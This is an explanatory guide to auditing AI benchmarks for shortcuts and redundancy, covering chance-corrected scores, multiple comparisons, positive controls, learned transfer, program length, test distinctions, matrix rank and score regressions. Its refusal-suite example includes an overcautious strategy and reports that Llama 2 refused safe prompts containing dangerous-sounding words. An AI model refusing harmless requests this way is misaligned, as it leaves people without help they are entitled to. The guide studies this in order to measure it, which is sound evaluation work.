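The corrected score is 0 for a strategy that scores at chance and 1 for one that matches the positive control. If a perfect score is possible, a strategy that scores 60% on two-option questions gets a corrected score of 20%, while one that scores 40% on ten-option questions gets 33%. If human experts score only 85% on a four-option test, a strategy that scores 40% gets (40 − 25)/(85 − 25), or 25%.

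The chance score should come from the best strategy that ignores the task, which may do better than random guessing. On the safety test with nine harmful requests for every harmless one, a coin flip scores 50% but always refusing scores 90%. A model that scores 95% gets a corrected score of 90% against the coin flip and only 50% against always refusing. For the tasks that ask for a measurement, Gao and colleagues found that the best single answer given without doing the experiment was correct in 4% of cases on average.

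### False alarms

When an auditor tests many strategies on many scenarios, some will do well by luck. Suppose 12 strategies each make 20 attempts at each of 20 four-option scenarios, with the options shuffled every time. A strategy that only guesses will pass five of its 20 attempts on average, but it has a 4.1% chance of passing nine or more. If the auditor treats nine passes as a sign of a shortcut and every strategy is guessing, the 240 comparisons will produce about ten false alarms.

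The usual correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.02% here and raises the cutoff from nine passes to 13. The higher cutoff makes real shortcuts much easier to miss. A shortcut that passes half the time has a 75% chance of reaching nine passes but only a 13% chance of reaching 13.

Missing a shortcut is usually worse than looking into a false alarm, so the auditor can keep the cutoff at nine passes and give each flagged pair of strategy and scenario 100 new attempts. A cutoff of 38 passes works well for this second test because guessing reaches it only 0.3% of the time, while a shortcut that passes half the time reaches it 99% of the time. The first test still misses a quarter of such shortcuts, and catching more of them without extra false alarms requires more than 20 attempts in that test.

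The rule of three has the same problem when the auditor wants many bounds to hold at once. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives a formula for error rates other than 5%, in which the upper bound for an error rate α is about −ln(α)/n. To be 95% confident in all 240 bounds together, the auditor sets α to 0.05/240, which changes the 3 in the rule to about 8.5. Certifying a rate below 1 in 10,000 then takes about 85,000 attempts per pair instead of 30,000.

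### Showing that the scenario can be passed

Without a positive control, an auditor can't tell a hard scenario from a broken one, because every strategy fails both. Many benchmarks use a reference solution as the control. *SkillsBench* (2026), for example, rejects any task whose reference solution doesn't pass every check.

A reference solution is weaker evidence if its author already knew the answer, because it shows that the scorer accepts a correct answer but not that anyone could find it from the information in the task. Gao and colleagues wrote a solver that could use only the agents' controls and instruments and could not see the hidden values, and it measured accurately enough on all 30 measurement tasks. Che and colleagues required two correct programs, written in different ways, to pass each task, because a scorer may accept only the approach its author had in mind. The ARC Prize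 Foundation uses another helpful check, testing people who have never seen the scenario, because they may misunderstand something that was obvious to its author. The auditor should also check how the control passed, since a person can find a shortcut too.

Even experts can't reliably pass some scenarios. Majumdar (2026) argues mathematically in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that no model can be perfectly reliable if the input is missing information that determines the right answer. For example, a scenario might ask for a letter in a client's favourite style without describing the style. If experts pass it only 60% of the time, the maintainers should add the missing information or at least stop treating 100% as the target.

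Williams and colleagues had nine tasks that no agent had passed at the time of review. Before calling these tasks hard, reviewers checked the instructions, tests, proposed solutions and logs for faults. Agents later solved four of the nine.

Testing a scorer on correct solutions can't show whether it also passes faulty ones, so the auditor also needs solutions that are nearly correct. Che and colleagues made 666 faulty programs, each lacking one required capability. Scorers that had been checked only against correct solutions passed 127 of them. The team traced these passes to 24 missing checks in 19 of the 36 tasks they examined. When they added the checks and rescored the work of nine models, only three results changed, so few of the agents had benefited from the gaps, though later ones might.

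### Strict and lenient pass marks

The strictest rule, rejecting any candidate that a shortcut ever passes, would throw out some good introductory scenarios. The ARC-AGI-3 level that random play wins 1 time in 355 is far over the foundation's general limit, but it is meant to show players how the game works. The foundation therefore tolerates occasional lucky wins on introductory levels and gives those levels the least weight in the score.

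Easy scenarios also help to separate weaker systems. Four of the seven agents that Gao and colleagues tested scored 0% on the advanced measurement tasks, so a benchmark with only those tasks would have ranked the four equally. On the basic measurement tasks, two of them scored 16.7%, one scored 5.6% and one scored 0%.

Williams and colleagues left out 28 of their 156 candidate scenarios because agents solved them too often. This keeps a benchmark difficult, but it isn't a test for shortcuts, because a good model may solve a scenario often without using one.

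A lenient rule lets a reference strategy's score rise gradually as scenarios are added. Suppose the keyword filter passes two of a suite's 20 scenarios, and the maintainers accept any candidate that no more than one reference strategy passes. They add 20 scenarios, and the filter passes eight of them. Its score rises from 10% to 25%, even though every new scenario followed the rule.

Adding several checks into one total can also be too lenient. *STAGE-Claw* accepts a task if it scores above 80 out of 100 across four kinds of check, so a task can fail a check worth less than 20 points and still be accepted. Separate pass marks for the shortcuts and the positive control are safer, because a well-organised task is useless if its scorer is broken.

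The maintainers can combine a fairly lenient rule for single scenarios with a cap on each shortcut's score across the whole suite. With a cap of 15%, they can add only one more scenario that the keyword filter passes to the 20-scenario example suite. If introductory scenarios count for a quarter of the usual weight, they can add four of those instead. If guessing alone scores highly on a suite, the maintainers should apply the cap to the chance-corrected score.

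## Testing whether one solution covers old and new scenarios

A candidate scenario may require nothing new even if every reference strategy fails it. Suppose the user in a proposed scenario for the refusal suite wants help strangling a neighbour. The keyword filter fails because "strangle" isn't on its list, but anyone can add the word in a few seconds, and the filter will then handle the request the same way it handles S1 and S2. The auditor therefore needs to know whether a single solution could cover the old and new scenarios, even if nobody has written it yet.

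An auditor can train a model or write a program to try to solve both the old and new scenarios. The auditor can also check the score matrix for signs that the candidate scenario adds no information about the strategies scored there.

### Training a model with the essential input missing

If a model trained only on the text of some questions about pictures can answer new ones without seeing the pictures, the questions share a shortcut. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, looked for such shortcuts in image and video benchmarks. They gave Qwen2-7B, a small language model, only the text of the questions and answer options. They split each benchmark at random into five parts. For each part, they trained a copy of the model on the other four and tested it on that part, so no copy was tested on questions it had trained on.

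| Benchmark | Score before training | Score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(Brown and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding the scores.)

The model gained most on VSI-Bench, which has questions about the size, number and position of objects in videos of rooms, and on CV-Bench, which has similar questions about images. The questions in both benchmarks come from templates, and the answers follow patterns. The answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench is "2". In the CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, "books" is the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that offer it, and "bookcase" is wrong in all 42 that offer it.

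An auditor who only ran an existing model without the images would miss these patterns. Before training, the model scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, about the same as its 24.2 on MMStar, whose questions were selected to need the image. Training added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions and 5.4 on MMStar.

MMMU requires a lot of subject knowledge. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image, but training Qwen2-7B on one part of the benchmark barely helped it on another. GPT-4o was probably relying on what it had learned before the test, which the simpler check of withholding part of the input already detects.

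Models can learn these patterns without being trained on the test. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the improvement may have had little to do with the video.

The auditor trains the model on the existing suite and tests it on a batch of new scenarios. Random splits like those in the experiment can make transfer look easier than it is, because questions about the same room may end up in both training and test sets. When Brown and colleagues kept all the questions about a room together, the gain on VSI-Bench fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points. The 17.0-point figure is more relevant to an audit, since a new scenario usually comes with its own setting.

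The auditor also has to decide which input to withhold. For a customer-service agent, this could be everything the agent reads from the database. For the refusal suite, the auditor could sort the words of each request alphabetically, which makes it hard to tell who wants to do what to whom. If a model trained on sorted requests also gets the candidates right, the answer can be predicted from which words appear, without their order.

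#### Finding and removing the questions with shortcuts

The test also gives each question its own score, which shows how well the model answers it without the image. Brown and colleagues use these scores in a procedure called iterative bias pruning:

1. Score every question with a model that has trained on the others.
2. Remove the batch of questions with the highest scores.
3. Train and score again on the remaining questions, because removing some questions changes the patterns in the rest.
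4. Stop after removing a set number of questions, or when no remaining question scores above a chosen limit.

The scores can come from a language model or from a *random forest*, a simple predictor that combines many decision trees. The random forest needs hand-made features, such as an object's average size in the training questions, but it trains in seconds and shows which features matter. For questions about object size, it relied almost entirely on the average size for that type of object. Dishwashers, for example, are all about the same size, so maintainers can drop the questions about them or find dishwashers of unusual sizes.

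Brown and colleagues also released a smaller version of VSI-Bench, but they made it with hand-written filters instead of this procedure, removing 2,768 of the 5,130 questions. The trained LLaVA-Video-7B's score fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The gap between the two scores, which measures how much the video helps, grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4 on average. When the automatic procedure worked within each question type, it widened the gap to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, less than the filters did.

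The filters that widened the gap removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones, so scores on the new version aren't comparable with the old ones. Removing questions may also have created new patterns, and Brown and colleagues did not repeat their test on the smaller benchmark. If maintainers find a shortcut in a batch of candidate questions before release, they can rewrite the questions instead of deleting them.

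#### When learned transfer is hard to interpret

A gain can come from learning the answer format. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often began its reply with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave these replies the score for a random guess. Marking them wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 points to 18.4. Gains also varied from about 13 to 18 points across repeated runs, so an auditor should train more than once before comparing two batches.

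A small gain doesn't prove that there is no shortcut, because a stronger model might find one. The random forest and the language model picked largely different questions for removal, which suggests that each misses some of what the other finds. Neither can detect a shortcut that uses the withheld input, such as a rule based on the picture's background. The method also needs hundreds of old scenarios to learn from, so it can't be used on a suite of 20 long agent tasks.

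### Writing one program for two scenarios

For games and puzzles, the auditor can write the shared solution as a program. The ARC Prize Foundation wanted every game in ARC-AGI-3 to differ from the others, so it checked whether a single program that solved two games could be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar.

Suppose an old game takes a program of 400 lines and a candidate takes 600. The auditor flags the pair if someone writes a joint program of 500 lines or fewer, which is half their combined length. If someone writes one in 450 lines, the two games evidently share most of their rules.

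But the result depends heavily on how well the separate programs were written. The 450-line joint program also solves the candidate, so the candidate never needed 600 lines. If the auditor replaces the 600-line program with the joint one, the total falls to 850 lines. The joint program is then only 47% shorter, and the auditor no longer flags the pair, although the games haven't changed.

With perfectly written programs, the rule would hardly ever flag anything. Let *a* and *b* be the lengths of the shortest programs for the two games, and *j* the length of the shortest joint program. Since the joint program solves each game on its own,

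j ≥ max(a, b) ≥ (a + b)/2

The rule flags the pair only if j is at most (a + b)/2, so all three lengths would have to be equal. The rule works in practice only because people write separate programs that are longer than necessary.

The rule can also miss the case that matters most in an audit. Suppose a 600-line program for an old game solves the candidate without any changes, and a separate program for the candidate takes 400 lines. The rule doesn't flag the pair, because the old program is only 40% shorter than the two programs together. An auditor can catch this case by dividing the number of lines that must be added to the old program to solve the candidate by the length of the separate program. Here the result is 0%. If the old program needed 40 more lines, it would be 10%.

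The saving from a joint program also depends on the programming language. Suppose two games each need 100 lines of their own, plus a 150-line routine for finding a path through a maze. The separate programs have 500 lines in total and the joint program has 350, so it is 30% shorter. In a language with a built-in path-finder, both totals are about 200 lines and the saving disappears. In theory, switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by no more than the length of a translator between the two languages. But a translator can be longer than any of the programs in the audit, so this limit gives little assurance that a saving found in one language would appear in another.

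No general method can find the shortest program for every task, so if nobody finds a short joint program, the games may be different or the programmers may not have tried hard enough. To make the comparison fairer, the auditor can have the same person or coding agent write all the programs with the same language, libraries and time limit, and remove comments before measuring their length. The programs should also have to win from several starting positions. Otherwise the shortest solution may be a list of winning moves, and two such lists can look unrelated even if the games have identical rules.

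### Counting the distinctions a candidate adds

The idea of judging a test by which solutions it distinguishes comes from research on *coevolution*, a type of machine learning in which solutions evolve together with the tests used to evaluate them. For example, a chess program might evolve against opponents that are also evolving. Researchers can't keep every opponent, so they need a way to choose among them.

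de Jong and Pollack, in *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*, define a distinction as an ordered comparison. If G(a, t) is the score of strategy *a* on test *t*, then *t* makes the distinction "*a* above *b*" when G(a, t) > G(b, t). The reverse, "*b* above *a*", is a separate distinction. The three crude strategies in the refusal example allow six distinctions:

| Distinction | Existing scenarios that make it | Candidate A | Candidate B |
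|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuse above keyword filter | S3 | No | No |
| Always refuse above always comply | S1, S2, S3 | Yes | No |
| Keyword filter above always refuse | S4 | No | No |
| Keyword filter above always comply | S1, S2 | Yes | No |
| Always comply above always refuse | S4 | No | Yes |
| Always comply above keyword filter | None | No | Yes |

Candidate A, the request to poison a colleague's coffee, only separates strategies that the suite already separates, while Candidate B, the question about killing a Python process, adds the missing distinction. Adding the careful reader to the list of strategies doesn't change this, because S1, S3 and S4 already score it higher than each of the crude strategies.

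It matters which of two strategies scores higher. In the experiments in *Automated Extraction of Problem Structure* (Bucci, Pollack and de Jong, 2004), any difference between two scores counted as a distinction. By that definition, Candidate B would add nothing, since S1 already gives "always comply" and the keyword filter different scores.

#### Why a limited set of tests can be enough

de Jong and Pollack call a set of tests *complete* for a list of strategies if it makes every distinction that any possible test could make between them. They prove that a complete set is as good as knowing the strategies' underlying abilities, in the following sense. One strategy *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. A strategy dominates another on a complete set of tests exactly when it dominates it on the underlying abilities.

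The proof assumes that *a* is better than *b* at some ability exactly when some possible test puts *a* above *b*. Suppose *a* dominates *b* on a complete set, but *b* is better at some ability. By the assumption, some possible test puts *b* above *a*. Because the set is complete, it also contains a test that puts *b* above *a*. This contradicts the fact that *a* scores at least as high as *b* on every test in the set. So *b* is not better at anything, and *a* is better at something because it scores higher on at least one test. The proof in the other direction is similar.

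In the refusal suite, the keyword filter dominates "always comply" on S1 to S4, but Candidate B shows that the filter is worse at helping with harmless requests that look dangerous. Without Candidate B, a reader would conclude that the filter is better in every way.

A complete set needs at most *n*(*n* − 1) tests for *n* strategies, one for each possible distinction. For 12 strategies, that is 132 tests, but fewer are usually enough because most tests make several distinctions.

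de Jong and Pollack also tried the idea in simple number games. In one of them, every solution and every test is a list of five numbers. A test looks only at the position of its own highest number, and a solution passes if its number there is at least as high. If no test covers a position, solutions can get worse there without anyone noticing. Several other ways of selecting tests led to this problem. The researchers' algorithm replaced a test with a new version only if the new one kept all the old distinctions and added at least one, and the solutions kept improving in all five positions. The longer account of this work, *Ideal evaluation from coevolution* (2004), reports the same pattern, with steady progress only for this method and a variant of it. These are artificial games with a known right answer, so they show that the method can work but not how much it would help with a real benchmark.

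#### Sorting scenarios into abilities

Bucci and colleagues sort tests by what they measure. If every strategy that fails one test also fails a second, and the second test is failed by at least one more strategy, they treat the second as a stricter version of the first and put both on one *axis*. Each axis represents an ability, with its tests in order of difficulty.

The refusal suite with Candidate B has two axes:

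- S1 fails only "always comply", and S3 fails both "always comply" and the keyword filter. They form an axis for recognising harmful requests.
- S4 fails only "always refuse", and Candidate B fails both "always refuse" and the keyword filter. They form an axis for recognising harmless requests.

Candidate B is therefore a harder test of an ability the suite already measures. This seems right, since S4 also checks whether the system helps with a harmless request. The suite had only an easy example of that before.

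The method also discards a test if the strategies that fail it are exactly those that fail at least one of two other tests. Suppose a new scenario combines an obviously dangerous request with a request for a recipe, and a system must refuse the first and help with the second. "Always refuse" and "always comply" both fail, and the keyword filter passes. S1 and S4 together already give the same information, at least about these strategies.

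*The challenge of accurate evaluation*, an essay on de Jong's website, gives an example from Nim, a game in which players take turns removing matches from rows. With one row of one match and another of three, the second player has nine strategies that lead to different results, and these fit on just two axes.

Finding the smallest number of axes is slow on a large matrix, so Bucci and colleagues use a quick method that sometimes finds too many. They tested it on two number games for which they knew the correct number of axes. Its estimates were close in one game, for up to 16 axes, and consistently too high in the other. An auditor can use the axes to see which scenarios belong together, but shouldn't report the axis count as the number of abilities a suite measures.

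#### What a count of distinctions leaves out

A second request like Candidate B adds no distinctions but still lowers both shortcuts' average scores, which may matter if the maintainers publish only averages. *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution* (Yo and de Jong, 2019) compares four ways of scoring solutions on a problem small enough to run every possible test. Its results suggest that combining the average score with a measure of how informative each test is may be more accurate. An auditor can do something similar by recording both the new distinctions and the change in the shortcuts' average scores.

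A new distinction between strategies may also be false. If a faulty scorer passed only "always comply" on a harmful request, the scenario would rank "always comply" above the keyword filter and look useful. It would also rank "always comply" above the careful reader, which should make the auditor suspicious. If a strategy involves chance, one lucky pass can create a distinction, so the auditor should repeat the runs before counting it.

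### Rank and a varied set of wrong solutions

The matrix that Luo and colleagues used to shorten a list of wrong programs can also show how many tests a programming problem needs. They give an example in which four wrong programs face four tests, with 1 for a failure:

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| w2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| w3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
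| w4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Test 3 is the sum of Tests 1 and 2, so it gives no new information about these programs. The matrix has rank 3, and Tests 1, 2 and 4 are enough to tell apart any two programs with different rows. A matrix of rank R needs at most R tests for this, because every other column is a weighted sum of those R columns, and sometimes fewer tests are enough.

A candidate scenario adds information in this sense if its column raises the rank. Candidate A doesn't, because its column is the same as S1's. Surprisingly, Candidate B doesn't either. For all four strategies in the refusal example,

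B = S3 + S4 − S1

The keyword filter, for instance, scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and "always comply" scores 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. An auditor who used only rank would reject Candidate B, even though it adds a distinction and widens the careful reader's lead. The old scenarios separate "always comply" from the keyword filter, but only in the filter's favour, and rank doesn't reflect which strategy did better.

The formula can also be wrong if the list of strategies is incomplete. Suppose the auditor adds an overcautious reader, which works out what the user wants but also refuses any request with a listed word. It passes S1, S3 and S4, so the formula predicts that it will pass Candidate B, but it refuses and fails. With this row in the matrix, adding Candidate B raises the rank from 3 to 4. Candidate B is also the only scenario that separates the overcautious reader from the careful one, since both score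 1.00 on the existing suite. The overcautious reader is a realistic strategy, since Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 refused safe prompts containing dangerous-sounding words.

Rank can't exceed the number of strategies, so with 12 strategies, at most 12 scenarios can count as new. Random variation has the opposite effect and makes too many scenarios count as new, because a column of scores that differ only by chance will usually raise the rank until it reaches that limit. Rank is therefore most useful when the auditor has a long list of strategies and reliable scores for all of them.

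#### Results from programming contests

Programming contests meet both conditions. Luo and colleagues' finished benchmark, TC-Bench, has 877 problems and 9,347 wrong programs. It measures what share of these programs an automatically written set of tests catches. They tried 13 language models with five methods of writing tests. The best combination, which used Anthropic's 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4, caught 62.96%.

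The benchmark uses a varied set of wrong programs because common mistakes can inflate the scores. Suppose 90 out of 100 wrong programs make the same mistake and the other ten each make a different one. Tests that catch only the common mistake score 90%. If the benchmark instead includes one program for each of the 11 mistakes, the same tests score 9%.

Something like this happened with real submissions. On a sample of 100 problems, one method caught nearly all the wrong programs in the full collection but only slightly more than half of those in TC-Bench. Choosing 20 wrong programs at random for each problem gave scores almost as high as the full collection did, so a smaller sample alone doesn't lower scores much. However, Luo and colleagues had also removed programs that fail more than 80% of tests, which probably explains part of the drop.

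Using a fixed number of wrong programs per problem doesn't work well either. One earlier benchmark used five, but some problems have a rank close to 30, so tests that catch all five could still miss most of the possible mistakes.

Luo and colleagues also had to check that the new tests were correct. One correct program was not enough, because it may produce an output even for an invalid input. But when they used many correct programs, the slow ones ran out of time on difficult tests and made valid tests look faulty. They chose eight fast, correct programs per problem. An auditor faces the same trade-off when choosing positive controls for scenarios with a time limit.

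#### Comparison with mutation testing

Software engineers often check their tests with *mutation testing*. A tool makes many copies of a correct program and changes one small thing in each, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The engineers run their tests on these copies, called mutants, and count how many fail at least one test. If a mutant passes every test, the tests may have a gap.

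Mutation testing needs only one correct program, while Luo and colleagues started with more than half a million wrong ones. But its mutants contain only the kinds of mistake the tool is built to make, which may differ from those people or AI systems make. Some changes also don't affect what the program does, so no test can catch them. Mutation scores can be inflated in the same way as scores based on contest submissions if many mutants fail the same easy test, and selecting a varied set by rank could help there too.

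A benchmark auditor can use the same idea by taking a solution that passes every scenario and making copies that each lack one ability. Che and colleagues made their faulty game programs this way. If a faulty copy passes the existing suite but fails the candidate scenario, the candidate tests something the suite missed. The overcautious reader in the refusal example is also a faulty copy, made by adding one bad rule to a careful reader.

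### Choosing a test

| Kind of scenario | Most suitable test | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Large batches of similar questions | Learned transfer | Hundreds of old questions and an input to withhold |
| Games, puzzles and simulations with clear rules | Program length | Someone who can write the solutions as code |
| Small suites of long or expensive tasks | Distinctions | A few varied strategies with reliable scores |
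| Tasks with many recorded wrong solutions | Matrix rank, with distinctions as a check | Hundreds of different solutions run on every scenario |

Scenarios such as negotiations or customer-service conversations can rarely be solved by a short program, and it may not be clear which input to withhold. For these, the auditor can count distinctions and add mutants of a capable agent, such as one that can't remember earlier messages or one that can't look anything up.

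The tests sometimes disagree, as they do about Candidate B. A shared solution that the auditor has trained or written is stronger evidence than a pattern in the matrix, because the auditor can run it on the next candidate. If the solution scores well on the suite, the auditor should add it to the reference strategies and recalculate the distinctions and the rank with the new row.

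## Measuring redundancy from scores

Many benchmarks publish only a table of scores, so the auditor has no solutions to read or rerun. The auditor can still use the table to measure how much of a new column the old ones predict. The same methods work whether a column holds one scenario or a whole benchmark, but they need many more rows than the refusal suite has.

### Comparing two columns

The simplest measure is *rank correlation*, which is high when two benchmarks put the models in nearly the same order. If n models have no tied scores, and dᵢ is the difference between model i's ranks on the two benchmarks, the usual formula (Spearman's) is

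ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If two benchmarks rank five models the same way except that the top two are swapped, Σdᵢ² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. Because only the order matters, an easy test and a hard test of the same skill can have a correlation of 1.

A correlation as high as 0.7 between a candidate and an old benchmark is normal. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its collection, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

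Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI cites a benchmark with results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. An auditor can check for this by recalculating the correlation for models released within a few months of each other.

The choice of models can reverse the sign of the correlation between two benchmarks' scores. Sha and Zhao compared scores on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, with scores on the story puzzles in MuSR. The correlation was about 0.5 across 4,576 models but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. They attribute the difference to model size, which affects scores on both tests.

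### Predicting a column from all the others

A benchmark that mixes mathematics and programming may correlate only moderately with a test of either one, yet be entirely predictable from the two together. To detect this, the auditor can fit a regression, which predicts each model's score as a weighted sum of its other scores. The usual measure of success is

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where yᵢ is model i's real score, ŷᵢ the predicted score and ȳ the average score. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the regression does no better than guessing the average every time.

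The auditor should calculate each ŷᵢ from a regression fitted without model i. Otherwise the regression can fit noise. With k other benchmarks and n models, even random scores give an average R² of about k/(n − 1), which is 0.42 for 11 benchmarks and 27 models.

The refusal suite is an extreme case. Because Candidate B equals S3 + S4 − S1, a regression fitted to all four strategies has an R² of 1, and the candidate looks completely redundant, as it did in the rank test. When the auditor leaves out one strategy at a time, the regression gets all four predictions wrong and R² falls to −3. (Three strategies don't settle the weights, so this calculation uses the smallest weights that fit.)

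However, the held-out test also fails here. Candidate A is an exact copy of S1, yet its held-out R² is about −0.5, mainly because "always comply" is the only strategy that fails Candidate A. When that strategy is held out, the other three rows contain no failures from which to predict its result. With so few strategies, the auditor should compare the columns directly and count distinctions.

In a larger matrix, the auditor may have to leave out whole families of models. If a matrix contains nine sizes of one model and the auditor leaves out only one, its scores can still be predicted from the other eight sizes. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* deals with this by keeping one setting of each model and one version of each benchmark, since near-copies would make prediction trivial.

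That study's matrix covers 84 models and 133 benchmarks, but less than a quarter of the scores are public. The researchers describe each model with two numbers and estimate how each benchmark's scores depend on them. When they hid known scores and predicted them, the median error was 4.6 points. When they used a well-chosen set of five benchmarks to predict the rest, the median error was 3.93 points. These predictions are accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but often not to rank the leading models, which may be only a point or two apart.

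#### AutoBencher's novelty score

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, use regression to search for new tests. If **v** holds the models' accuracies on a new dataset and **v̂** the accuracies that a regression predicts from the existing datasets, then

novelty = 1 − ρ(**v̂**, **v**)

The novelty score is near 0 if the old datasets predict the new ranking. MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, has little novelty compared with older benchmarks because its ranking of models has a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from ARC, a set of school science questions.

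In AutoBencher, a language model proposes topics and writes questions about them using material that the tested models can't access, such as Wikipedia articles. It then uses one model's accuracy to propose harder topics. After eight rounds of five topics, the program picks the topic with the best combination of novelty, difficulty and spread between models. A run costs about $15.

| Subject | Novelty of human-written tests | Novelty of AutoBencher's tests |
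|---|---|---|
| History | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Economics | 0.13 | 0.43 |
| Science | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Several languages | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| Mathematics | 0.24 | 0.84 |

Li and colleagues sum this up as a 27% drop in rank correlation, which matches the average fall for history, economics and science in percentage points. One of the topics was Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. Google's Gemini Pro fell from an average rank of 6 on the existing economics tests to 16 on Fordism, while the much smaller OpenChat-3.5 rose from 8 to 2. (These models date from 2024 or earlier.)

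Some of the novelty may be luck. With 50 questions per topic, a model that knows half the answers will typically score about 7 points too high or too low, and picking from 40 topics gives the program more chances to mistake these errors for novelty. Li and colleagues reward a wide spread between models partly to guard against this. Even a real change in the ranking may only show which models learned more about Fordism, which reflects their training data more than a new ability.

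The formula also fits the regression to the same models whose ranking it then predicts, which is the weakness that made Candidate B look redundant. If there are nearly as many old datasets as models, the regression can fit almost any new dataset's scores, and the novelty will be close to zero. An auditor who uses the measure should predict each model's accuracy from a regression fitted to the other models.

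### Counting components

*Principal component analysis* looks at all the columns together. The auditor first rescales every column to the same average and spread, then finds the weighted sum of columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This is the first component. The second captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If the components capture amounts λ₁, λ₂ and so on, two useful summaries are

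share of the first component = λ₁ / Σλᵢ

effective number of dimensions = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

The second formula gives 1 if one component captures everything, and K if K components capture equal amounts. For two columns with correlation r, it simplifies to 2/(1 + r²). Sha and Zhao found a correlation of 0.96 between MMLU-Pro and BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, so by this formula the pair has about 1.04 dimensions. Both are among the six benchmarks in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. The six together have about 1.7 dimensions.

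Two columns with a correlation of −0.96 also have 1.04 dimensions, although one nearly reverses the other's ranking and so adds many distinctions. An auditor who sees a low number of dimensions should therefore check the signs of the correlations before calling a benchmark redundant.

A high number of dimensions can also mislead, because random results spread over many components. On one version of the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, with 1,140 tasks and 153 models, Sha and Zhao measured 28.9 dimensions, but only eight or nine were stronger than chance would produce. They recommend using the number to compare benchmarks and find likely redundancy, and warn against reading it as a count of abilities.

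### An audit of 12 physical-AI benchmarks

*A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* applies most of these measures to benchmarks for models that must understand physical space, such as those that control robots. The researchers started with 51 benchmarks and 152 models. They kept 12 benchmarks that recent reports often use and 51 models with scores on at least eight of the 12. Most scores came from published sources, and they ran 159 missing evaluations themselves.

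All 66 pairs of benchmarks had positive rank correlations, with a mean of 0.487. Two pairs were close to substitutes. EmbSpatial and CV-Bench, which ask about the position, depth and number of objects, correlated at 0.876. Where2Place and RefSpatial-Bench, which ask a model to point to a place in an image, correlated at 0.860.

The researchers then predicted scores on each benchmark from the other 11, leaving out one model at a time. They used ridge regression, which keeps the weights small to limit overfitting. The held-out R² ranged from 0.319 for RealWorldQA to 0.727 for Where2Place. Nine of the 51 models are different sizes of InternVL3.5, and several others are retrained versions of models in the matrix, so these values may be somewhat too high.

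The researchers tested how the redundancy affects a leaderboard by replacing each of the two near-substitute pairs with its average and ranking the models again. Twenty-two of the 51 models moved by three or more places. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 dropped eight places, while GPT-4o, which is relatively weak at pointing, rose nine. The researchers don't claim the new ranking is the correct one, since merging the pairs is also a choice.

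#### Choosing a smaller suite

The audit also looks for a small suite that keeps most of the information. It adds one benchmark at a time, choosing the one with the highest utility:

U = g(1 − R²)

Here R² measures how well the benchmarks already chosen predict the new one, and g measures how far apart the models' scores are. Multiplying the two means that a benchmark needs both a good spread and new information. The measure of spread is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

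g = ΣᵢΣⱼ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

where x̄ is the average of the n scores.

| Order chosen | Benchmark | g | R² in the selection rule | Held-out R² from all 11 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RefSpatial-Bench | 0.343 | 0.000 | 0.721 |
| 2 | MindCube | 0.153 | 0.087 | 0.599 |
| 3 | VSI-Bench | 0.153 | 0.254 | 0.421 |
| 4 | BLINK | 0.106 | 0.087 | 0.378 |
| 5 | Where2Place | 0.265 | 0.783 | 0.727 |
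| 6 | RealWorldQA | 0.069 | 0.442 | 0.319 |
| 7 | SAT | 0.097 | 0.668 | 0.468 |
| 8 | OmniSpatial | 0.071 | 0.673 | 0.453 |
| 9 | RoboSpatial | 0.103 | 0.816 | 0.351 |
| 10 | EmbSpatial | 0.057 | 0.824 | 0.463 |
| 11 | ERQA | 0.104 | 0.946 | 0.706 |
| 12 | CV-Bench | 0.039 | 0.895 | 0.614 |

Where2Place has the second-highest g, but the rule skips it three times because RefSpatial-Bench already predicts most of its scores. The first four benchmarks it selects provide 78.5% of the utility of all 12. They cover pointing, building a picture of a scene from several views, video, and comparing images. When the researchers started the rule with a different benchmark, at least three of these four remained in the first four places.

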